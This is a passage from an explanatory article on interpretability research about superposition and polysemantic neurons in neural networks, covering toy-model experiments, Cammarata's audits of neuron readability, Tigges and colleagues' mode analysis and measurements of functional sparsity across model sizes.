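Elhage and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which implies that *m* dimensions can still hold at most on the order of `m / (p log(1/p))` recoverable features, where `p` is the fraction of inputs in which each feature occurs. If features go from occurring in one in 100 inputs to one in 1,000, this limit rises almost sevenfold.

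The effect of sparsity is not specific to this network. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyzes a different small model, in which features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their values have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is nonzero with probability *p*, and uniform between −1 and 1 when nonzero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5*p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is below 0.6. This is close to the threshold in the two-feature calculation, though the two models have different losses and features.

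A neuron shared by many features also fires more often than any one of them occurs. If each feature occurs once in a million tokens, a neuron that fires on 1 percent of tokens could respond to about 10,000 such features.

From this difference between the sparsity of neurons and features, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. In an ordinary model, an inactive neuron takes as much computation as an active one, so reserving a neuron for a rare feature is wasteful. If only active neurons took computation, one could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more computation. Mixture-of-experts models save some of this computation by skipping whole blocks of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no direct test of the prediction.

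### Adding neurons to the small model

The experiments so far don't involve polysemantic neurons. The network applies no nonlinear function to `h`, so its bottleneck has no neurons and, like the residual stream, no privileged basis.

To find out what happens in a layer with neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

`h = ReLU(W x)`

`x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)`

Each coordinate of `h` is now a neuron, and `W` shows directly which features activate it. The researchers trained networks with 10 features and 5 neurons. Training often ended in poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. When the features were common, the neurons were monosemantic. As the features became rarer, neurons began to represent two features and then more, and some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

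The researchers point out a weakness in this experiment. Copying the input requires no nonlinear function, so the hidden ReLU only hinders the network, and training leads the network to bypass it where possible. If the hidden layer has biases, for instance, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing.

They therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require ReLU. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each neuron again represented a single feature when the features were common, but when they were rare enough, many neurons became polysemantic and the network handled more than 20 features. Whether this result carries over to real MLP layers depends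 partly on how the network computes with shared neurons and how much interference between weights this causes.

At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons were monosemantic and a few were highly polysemantic. Others had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. The strongest activations of these neurons almost always came from the main feature, and weaker activations came from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found the same pattern in language models, where a neuron is often easy to interpret in the texts that activate it most strongly and harder to interpret in others. Under superposition, then, neurons need not be even mixtures of features. If most neurons in a language model responded mainly to one feature, that would fit these intermediate networks, unless their remaining activity also turned out to be related to that feature.

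### A test on language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) is the most direct attempt to connect the bottleneck model with real language models. It aims to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore used the same kind of network but made some features more frequent than others, just as some words are more frequent in text. They also controlled the amount of superposition by adding a term to the training rule that either shrank the feature vectors or pushed them toward length one.

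With little superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss came from those it left out. The loss therefore fell with added dimensions at a rate that depended on how quickly the features' frequencies declined. With strong superposition, the network represented nearly every feature, and its loss came from interference between them. Directions in a space of *m* dimensions can be arranged so that their squared overlaps average about 1/*m*, so the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency distributions.

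Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They looked at the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. It has one row per token, and the researchers treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. More than 50,000 tokens have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/*m* as the models became wider. To compare losses, the researchers fitted

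`loss = C / m^a + constant`

where the constant stands for the error that greater width cannot remove. The theory predicts that *a* is 1. The fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

If this theory is right, larger models will still use superposition, but their features will interfere with each other less. Going from 1,000 dimensions to 4,000, for example, reduces the average squared overlap between features from 0.001 to 0.00025, and a typical overlap from about 0.03 to 0.016. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues are consistent with this. As long as features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network represented, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition in training so that smaller models can match larger ones. They also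 note that models beyond 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, which their theory does not cover.

The evidence is weaker than the match in exponents suggests. Random directions in *m* dimensions also have squared overlaps that average 1/*m*, so this trend does not show that training arranged the rows specially. With so many more tokens than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable unless most rows are close to zero. Most rows are not close to zero, and this is more informative than the overlap trend because a model without superposition would represent a few thousand tokens and neglect the rest. Wider models are also usually deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the depth-dependent part of the loss shrinks at a similar rate.

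More importantly for polysemantic neurons, the head reads from the residual stream and contains no neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the study did not measure the intermediate layers. The study therefore supports superposition only at the end of the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects something similar.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Lecomte and colleagues found that the random weights at the start of training can also leave unrelated features in the same neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, they call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second cause that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

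They studied a network much like the bottleneck model, but with at least as many hidden units as features and a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. At the start, every feature has a small random weight to every unit. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from all of them. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature connects to a single unit, usually the one it had the strongest connection to at the start.

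Two features may start out closest to the same unit. With *m* units, any given pair has a 1/*m* chance of this, and *n* features form about *n*²/2 pairs, so about *n*²/(2*m*) pairs collide. If both features have weights of the same sign, each produces a false reading of the other, and training removes one of them from the unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false readings, as it does with the weights +1 and −1, and the unit keeps both features. About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which leaves roughly *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic units.

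Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units matched this estimate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic units out of 256, and 4 out of 4,096, where there are 16 units for every feature. Spare units make such accidents rarer but do not prevent them, and the expected number falls below one only when *m* exceeds *n*²/4.

In these networks, a shared unit has one feature on its positive pole and the other on its negative pole, so anyone who counted the poles separately would call both monosemantic. The same is true of the two-feature example with weights +1 and −1. Counts of monosemantic poles can therefore miss the simplest form of sharing, whether it comes from superposition or from chance.

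The training data also made it easy for accidental sharing to persist. Each input contained only one feature, so a shared unit never had to represent two at once. If features often occurred together, sharing would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Rare features in text may seldom occur together, but the one-feature setup does not show how often they would have to before training separated them.

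*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) also found that training affects whether neurons become polysemantic. Its networks had 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from 64 input dimensions. Depending on the learning rate, training produced mostly polysemantic or mostly monosemantic neurons, with the same loss. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Starting the neurons with negative biases, which made them hard to activate at first, produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. These networks still had about 64 polysemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that those neurons jointly adjust the confidence of the network's output, so some polysemantic neurons may be useful for reasons other than saving space.

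### How to tell the causes apart

A polysemantic neuron looks the same whether it comes from a shortage of neurons or an accident of training. Several experiments could help distinguish the two causes, though most are easier to run in small networks than in language models.

One way to distinguish sharing for lack of space from accidental sharing is to add neurons while keeping the features fixed. Sharing for lack of space should end once there are enough neurons, while accidental sharing declines gradually and continues beyond that point. In a language model, however, the number of features is unknown and may be practically unlimited. A larger model might use its extra neurons for features that the smaller one did not represent, and stay as polysemantic as before.

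Another test is to train the same model several times from different random weights. If the sharing is accidental, different features should share neurons each time. Under superposition, the pairings should partly repeat, because features that exclude one another are better suited to sharing a neuron. But a language model presumably has a vast number of rare, unrelated features, and almost any two of them could share a neuron equally well. Different pairings would therefore fit both explanations, though repeated pairings would be evidence against pure chance.

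Measuring how well the model performs without the sharing would be more informative. If a different initialization or learning rate gives a model of the same size with monosemantic neurons and an equal loss, the original sharing was not needed. If the loss rises, or the model represents fewer features, the sharing was helping the model fit its features into a limited number of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found no increase in loss in their main task, and in a harder task involving absolute values, the more monosemantic networks even had lower losses. But they gave the networks twice as many neurons as features, so the result does not apply to networks that are short of neurons.

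Researchers can also look for superposition directly by counting the features they can read from a layer. Finding more features than neurons would show that the layer stores more features than it could if each had its own neuron. A list of polysemantic neurons cannot show this. In a language model, researchers must first find the features, usually by dictionary learning, so the count is only as reliable as that method.

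Before using any of these tests, researchers have to check that the neuron represents more than one thing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that earlier work did not check whether the inputs that activate a supposedly polysemantic neuron contain the same word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and loans may, like the "John" neuron in Llama, respond only to the word. In that case, a shortage of neurons or an accident of training isn't needed to explain its behavior.

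## The view that most neurons already have one main job

Cammarata argues that most supposedly polysemantic neurons never mixed unrelated things. If he is right, there would be little polysemanticity to explain by a shortage of neurons or an accident of training. He helped write *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and his essay revises conclusions that he and many others drew from it. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

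The thesis is about what neurons mean, and it would make sense even in a network where most neurons were active. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese-language account of the essay, 高 (2026) writes that "clean" means a network has a coherent organization that people can read directly, not that every neuron does exactly one thing. Tigges and colleagues address sparsity in the companion paper, where they measure functional sparsity.

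### Retraining an image classifier

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a major reason researchers came to think that deep networks mix unrelated features in the same neurons. When they first studied the network, they found almost none of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Superposition seemed a natural explanation, since a layer near the output has to represent many kinds of object with a limited number of neurons.

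Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that flaws in the original architecture overloaded the later layers, and that the weak visualization tools of the time made those layers look even harder to interpret than they were.

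A network of the same size, trained on the same images, therefore worked without the mixtures, so a shortage of neurons alone cannot have caused them in the original. However, the two networks may not have had the same features to store, because changing a network's architecture can change what it learns.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a network that runs short of neurons starts combining unrelated concepts in single neurons, the small versions should have had many such neurons. He found that their neurons were readable too, but covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for specific cars.

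A more extreme experiment reduced one early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. 高 reports that all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to circles.

This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, only rare features shared neurons, while common ones either had a neuron to themselves or went unrepresented. Curves and circles are common in photographs. When features that occurred together had very little room, those networks merged them into one, much as the ten curve detectors became a single neuron. The squeezed layer therefore behaved roughly as superposition would predict for common, related features.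 A harder test would squeeze a layer that has to store thousands of rare, unrelated features, such as facts about particular people. The 300-fold comparison is stronger evidence because specific kinds of car are fairly rare, but an image classifier only has to distinguish a fixed list of categories, whereas text has no such limit on the number of rare things worth remembering.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit

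Cammarata now thinks that the optimized images in *Zoom In* misled the people who studied the cat-and-car neuron. An optimizer adds whatever raises the activation. It tended to add whiskers and fur, whether or not the neuron depended on them, because the training set contained so many cats and dogs.

His team therefore made the optimizer stay close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also examined the images that push the neuron's sum below zero. In the new interpretation, as 高 describes it, the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, tapering car fronts and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

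Whether this makes the neuron monosemantic depends on what counts as one concept. A commenter on *StefanHex's Shortform* questioned the distinction between one meaning and several. The commenter argued that people find "cat faces" coherent and "cat faces and car fronts" incoherent because of how they divide up the world, and that "V shapes" is another category they already have. A neuron for cat faces would also respond to kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield, yet probably no one would call it polysemantic for that. On this argument, redescribing the neuron reveals more about our categories than about the network.

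The commenter is right that the network alone does not determine which categories count as single, but some descriptions are still objectively better because they predict the neuron's responses more accurately. Unlike "cats and cars", "V shapes" gives a reason to expect a response to flames or jets of water. If new photographs confirm such predictions, "V shapes" is the better description, however unnatural the category seems. It would be wrong if cats with round faces excited the neuron as much as foxes do.

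The second reinterpretation concerns the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons in a later layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that neurons further on would recover it. Superposition requires this recovery, because information stored in a combination of neurons is useless unless something reads the combination. Cammarata later traced the circuit again and found that "nothing reads that combination".

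According to 高, the team used AI agents to trace the circuit and switch off connections one at a time. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly faces the camera. Images optimized for these neurons came out as dogs because the training set contained far more dogs than cars. A car photographed from the front activates them for the same reason a dog does, and the signal then passes to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

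Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no one who has published one. If he is right, the original example of superposition in a trained network no longer holds. But the experiments with small networks do not depend on that example. They show that networks can learn to share neurons among unrelated features when the features are rare enough.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", so anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

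高 gives a longer example from images. A neuron at first detects only rapeseed flowers, then extends to other yellow things, and then to round ones. It also starts responding to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but a person who compares the flowers with the broccoli will see an arbitrary mixture.

Recursive generalization and superposition both allow a neuron to have several meanings, but one meaning is a better clue to the others under recursive generalization. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron just because they rarely occur together, so knowing that a neuron responds to chess gives almost no clue to what else it responds to. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning grows out of an existing one, so the known meanings suggest where to look for the rest. Related meanings are also less likely to mislead a reader, who cannot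 tell "diy" from "do it yourself" by seeing the neuron fire, but for whom confusing those two matters much less than confusing chess with tax law.

The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on. He has since watched neurons develop during training, and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, even in the least readable neurons he could find when he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture. Those neurons came to respond to too many features, but the added features were close to the ones they already responded to.

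With enough steps, though, one can connect almost any two things. Weather reports lead to harvests, harvests to farm subsidies, and subsidies to tax law. A plausible chain constructed after seeing a neuron's meanings is therefore poor evidence that the neuron acquired them through those steps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience, where researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

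For recursive generalization, one such test would pair meanings from different neurons at random and ask the same judge to connect them. If the judge found a convincing chain nearly as often for random pairs as for real ones, the chains would not be evidence of how neurons develop. The order in which a neuron picks up its meanings during training is better evidence. If the neuron responds to "diy" before "do it yourself", and most neurons show the same kind of order, then chance is an unlikely explanation for the pairings. Cammarata's observations are about this order, so they are more persuasive than the finished chains, but they are still his own interpretation of the neurons he chose to follow.

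### An audit of a language model

Two studies from 2023 had suggested that neurons are harder to interpret in language models than in image classifiers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used AI to write explanations of neurons, and about 1.7 percent of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

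Cammarata has done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counted the positive and negative poles of each neuron separately.

| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90 percent |
| Two related jobs | about 7 percent |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4 percent |

He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and little difference between mixture-of-experts models and dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

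The change from 1.7 percent to 90 percent reflects different models and a different question as well as better tools. The OpenAI project measured how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, while the audit tests whether a pole has one main job. A pole could easily have one main job that nobody has yet described well enough to predict when it fires.

Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81 percent of neurons have one main job on both sides. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated, as in the small networks where training stored one feature on each pole of a unit. The three categories add up to about 100 percent, so nearly any pole with two unrelated jobs would have to be among those not yet understood. In a model with a million neurons,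 and so two million poles, 2 to 4 percent is still 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages because they depend on layer depth, on what one counts as a single thing, and especially on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In his experience, including weak activations mostly adds related meanings and seldom makes a neuron unreadable.

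Whether a neuron appears to have one main job may depend on which activations a researcher counts as strong. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10 and only 1 percent of its activations are above 2. A researcher who looks at the top 1 percent will include activations just above 2, while one who looks at everything above half the maximum will include nothing below 5. Cammarata prefers not to apply one rule to all neurons, because each learns its own range. That may be reasonable given those differences, but it makes his percentages harder for others to reproduce.

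In the sets of poles he examined most closely, which he describes as relatively small samples, about 97 percent were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. If he had examined 100 poles, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 92 to 99 percent, so sample size is probably not the main source of doubt. Errors in judging which poles are arbitrary mixtures could change the result much more, in either direction. For instance, his own tool flagged unrelated jobs in the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat".

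Other specialists were skeptical, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

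Independent checks would be valuable because a lot of money may now depend on this line of research. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took particular interest in Cammarata's work. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90 percent figure.

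### Switching off weak activations

The companion paper replaces much of this personal judgment with measurements. Tigges and colleagues tested three ways in which neurons might be the wrong units to study, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Individual neurons might seldom have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions had meaning. Each neuron might respond strongly to so many different inputs that no short description could cover them. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

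The researchers first looked for the activations that matter. The blocks, or experts, that the router chooses for a token contain 4,096 neurons in each layer. According to inneratom-ai, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

They did not change the shared expert, an additional block that processes every token. If its neurons are included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, so functional sparsity across all active neurons was about 82 percent rather than 92. These figures come from a single model, though inneratom-ai has since repeated the measurement on 23.

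A 2.9 percent rise in loss is modest but not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.058, which raises perplexity by about 6 percent. Luo and colleagues allowed a rise of only 1 percent when they measured functional sparsity. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those whose gate and up sums are both negative. This suggests that removing weak activations hurt reasoning more than the average loss indicates.

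A model can also forget rare facts with little change in its average loss. Suppose that a fact matters on one token in a million, and that forgetting it adds 5 to the loss on that token, which means giving the right word about 150 times less probability. The average loss then rises by only 0.000005, so the model could forget about 11,600 such facts before the average rose by 0.058. Features for such rare facts are sparse in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, and should share neurons if their account is right. Removing weak activations would erase these facts only if the model stores them in weak activations, so a rare fact that strongly activates a neuron would survive. The average loss cannot show whether the facts were erased or survived.

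In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, many neurons had one main feature at high activations and a mixture at lower ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the weaker activations of language model neurons also mix unrelated features, the mixture seems to contribute little to the model's performance on ordinary text.

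### Grouping a neuron's activity into modes

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by comparing circuits, and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question. They traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activation in a given context and how later neurons use its output. These connections form a subcircuit, and a neuron may take part in different subcircuits in different texts. The researchers then grouped similar subcircuits into clusters called modes, each representing one computational function.

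This method avoids some arguments about whether two texts are about the same thing. The "John" neuron in Llama, for instance, has a single effect in texts that look unrelated. A neuron whose texts look alike can still fail the test if the model uses it differently in each. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one mode or one whose effects were far more important than those of the others. Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few, and the researchers could identify them.

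The number of modes still depends on the rule that any clustering method needs for how different two subcircuits must be to count as separate modes. A looser rule gives fewer modes. The paper's comparison of neurons with random directions helps detect a rule that is too loose, since a rule that gave almost anything a single mode would do the same for random directions.

A neuron's dominant mode can also coexist with rare, unrelated ones. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Interpreting its firing as a sign of Colorado would usually be right, but would be wrong in the unusual cases where a mistake is hardest to notice. Under the superposition account, we would also expect such neurons if one feature is much more common or important than the others that share its neuron.

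The researchers write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". They limit their conclusion to a neuron's important activations, which they think have a small set of functions that a short description can cover. Shone and Dunlap, who studied what neurons contribute to the output of a different model, found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

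### Testing the descriptions

Descriptions of neurons are hard to trust, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether theirs could predict what the neurons do. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in ordinary language. The researchers then gave another model, the judge, only that description to work from.

In one test, the judge distinguished passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is easy because random text seldom mentions Colorado or anything close to it, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would do well. Distinguishing Colorado from Utah, or from the word "tornado", would be a much better test of whether the description is precise.

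A description can also score well when the neuron responds to other things. Suppose the neuron fires in half of the passages. A description that missed a tenth of those passages, and made no mistakes on the random ones, would score 95 percent, even though one firing in ten had nothing to do with the description. A polysemantic neuron could also do well with a longer description. If a neuron responds to ten unrelated subjects, a list of all ten will predict its firing accurately, so a high score doesn't show that the neuron has only one job.

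The same accuracy would be less impressive in ordinary use, where most neurons are silent most of the time. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it is silent. The judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 passages, but also nearly 5,000 in which the neuron was silent. The neuron would have fired in fewer than 2 percent of the passages the judge picked.

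In a more demanding test, the judge simulated the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the simulated activations in its place. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that they considered repairable. If switching off a neuron added 0.010 to the loss on some text, and they considered 0.008 of that repairable, the simulated activations would repair about 0.0058.

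Simulation requires the judge to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as when, and it gives more weight to errors that affect the model. It is therefore better evidence than detection that the descriptions capture something the model uses. But the figure applies only to high activations, so this test also leaves out weak ones. Even among the high ones, more than a quarter of the restorable damage remained.

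Giving the judge the descriptions also allowed the researchers to produce new text that made neurons fire more strongly than they had anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that was merely plausible probably could not achieve this, because the text has to contain what drives the neuron. For a neuron with several meanings, however, text about one of them might be enough. The test can therefore confirm that a description identifies something that excites a neuron, but not that it is the only thing that does.

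*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that all of these results also depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something new or unexpected, and a description that works on familiar text may fail in those cases. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behavior, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. On random passages, a reader who sees the word "Colorado" can guess that a Colorado neuron will fire. A text that mentions a tornado but never Colorado would test whether the description adds anything.

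## Whether larger models use a smaller share of their neurons

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model, so those figures cannot show how sparsity changes as models grow. Other researchers have since compared the functional sparsity of models of different sizes, meaning the share of neurons that a model can do without. In most model families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more neurons that the number they need on each token usually goes up.

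### Measuring sparsity without zeros

Activations in gated models are almost never exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) allows a direct comparison within one model, which contains both gated SiLU neurons and neurons that square the output of a ReLU. About 85.7 percent of the squared-ReLU activations were zero, compared with 0.00000118 percent (roughly one in 85 million) of the gated ones.

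Even so, a model with only gated neurons could do without many of them. When the researchers kept the strongest 288 of every 576 neurons, the loss rose by 0.14 percent, and when they kept the strongest 115, it rose by 2.6 percent. Counting zeros would have suggested that the model needed every neuron. Counting zeros can also overstate how many neurons a ReLU model needs, since a nonzero activation may be too small to matter. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found that the share of neurons the model needed was 61 percent lower than the share with nonzero activations.

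Researchers therefore rank the neurons and see how many of the lowest-ranked ones they can remove. The result depends on how they rank them. Some methods for speeding up models use only the gate, but an activation is the product of the gate and the up sum. A neuron with a gate of 0.1 and an up sum of 20 has an activation of 2, four times that of a neuron with a gate of 1 and an up sum of 0.5. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) compared ranking by the gate with ranking by the up sum in Llama-3.2-3B, with 85 percent of neurons switched off. Average accuracy was 9.8 percentage points higher with the up sum.

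Luo and colleagues also take the neuron's output vector into account, so a neuron with a small activation can survive if its output vector is long. They choose a cut-off for each layer that gives every layer the same relative error:

`error = |sum of the removed neurons' outputs| / |output of the whole layer|`

They then increase this error until perplexity is 1 percent higher than in the full model.

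### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues use the simpler top-p rule, which keeps activations, largest first, until their sizes add up to a fraction *p* of the total. The rule requires no extra training, and keeping a fixed number of neurons instead gave very similar results. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps 99 percent of its accuracy, averaged over nine standard tasks.

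The table shows critical sparsity for pretrained models from three families. The last two columns are calculated from the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer.

| Model | Critical sparsity | Neurons in the model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 180,000 | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 348,000 | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 737,000 | 225,000 |
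| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 1,333,000 | 345,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 131,000 | 73,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 229,000 | 116,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 459,000 | 221,000 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 117,000 | 62,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 251,000 | 124,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 396,000 | 114,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 530,000 | 207,000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 664,000 | 188,000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 1,769,000 | 608,000 |

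Critical sparsity rises with every increase in model size in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen2.5 it goes up and down, and the number of neurons needed falls twice from one size to the next. Szatkowski and colleagues think this may be partly because the depth and width of the Qwen models do not grow in step.

Much of the increase in neurons needed per token comes from added layers. Gemma 3 27B needs 3.9 times as many as the 1B model, but it also has 62 layers instead of 26. The average number needed per layer rises only from about 3,400 to 5,600.

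Training after pretraining can change critical sparsity as much as model size does. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B has a critical sparsity of 84.1 percent, ten percentage points above the pretrained version. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, instruction tuning lowered it from 71.2 to 59.8 percent.

The researchers also looked for redundancy without switching anything off. They recorded a layer's activations over a batch of tokens and computed the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If `q_k` is the proportion of the variation along direction `k`, as measured by singular values, then

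`effective rank = exp(−sum over k of q_k ln q_k)`

Four directions with equal proportions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Effective rank as a fraction of the layer's width fell as model size increased in both Gemma and Llama.

This is weaker evidence for sparsity than the switching-off experiments. If every token activated one neuron of its own, activity would be extremely sparse, yet the effective rank would be as high as possible. The effective rank also cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch. With a batch of 2,000 tokens, it could be at most 29 percent of the layer's width in Gemma 3 1B and 9 percent in the 27B model. Unless the batches were large, this limit would have caused some of the fall regardless of what the models had learned.

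### Differences between tasks

The share of its neurons that a model needs can vary widely between tasks. LLaDA-8B, which writes text by gradually filling in masked tokens, has a critical sparsity of 83 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Its critical sparsity is 51 percent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Szatkowski and colleagues also found large differences between tasks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A model usually tolerated more sparsity on tasks where it was more accurate, but there were many exceptions.

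Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also a lenient measure, since an answer stays correct as long as the right option still scores highest. Removing neurons can distort a model's output probabilities long before it changes the answer to a test question. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, measuring how much of a model is needed to reproduce its full output distribution, the probability it gives to every possible next token.

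Luo and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell under different limits on the rise in perplexity. Accuracy on reading comprehension fell by an average of 0.3 points at a limit of 1 percent, 2.2 points at 5 percent and 3.6 points at 10 percent. Accuracy on commonsense questions never fell by more than 0.5 points on average, so testing only those would have made the looser limits look almost harmless.

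### Share and number in 23 models

In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The group took this limit from Tigges and colleagues, whose 92.2 percent cut had raised the loss by that amount. Seventeen of the models were dense and six were mixtures of experts, and they ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

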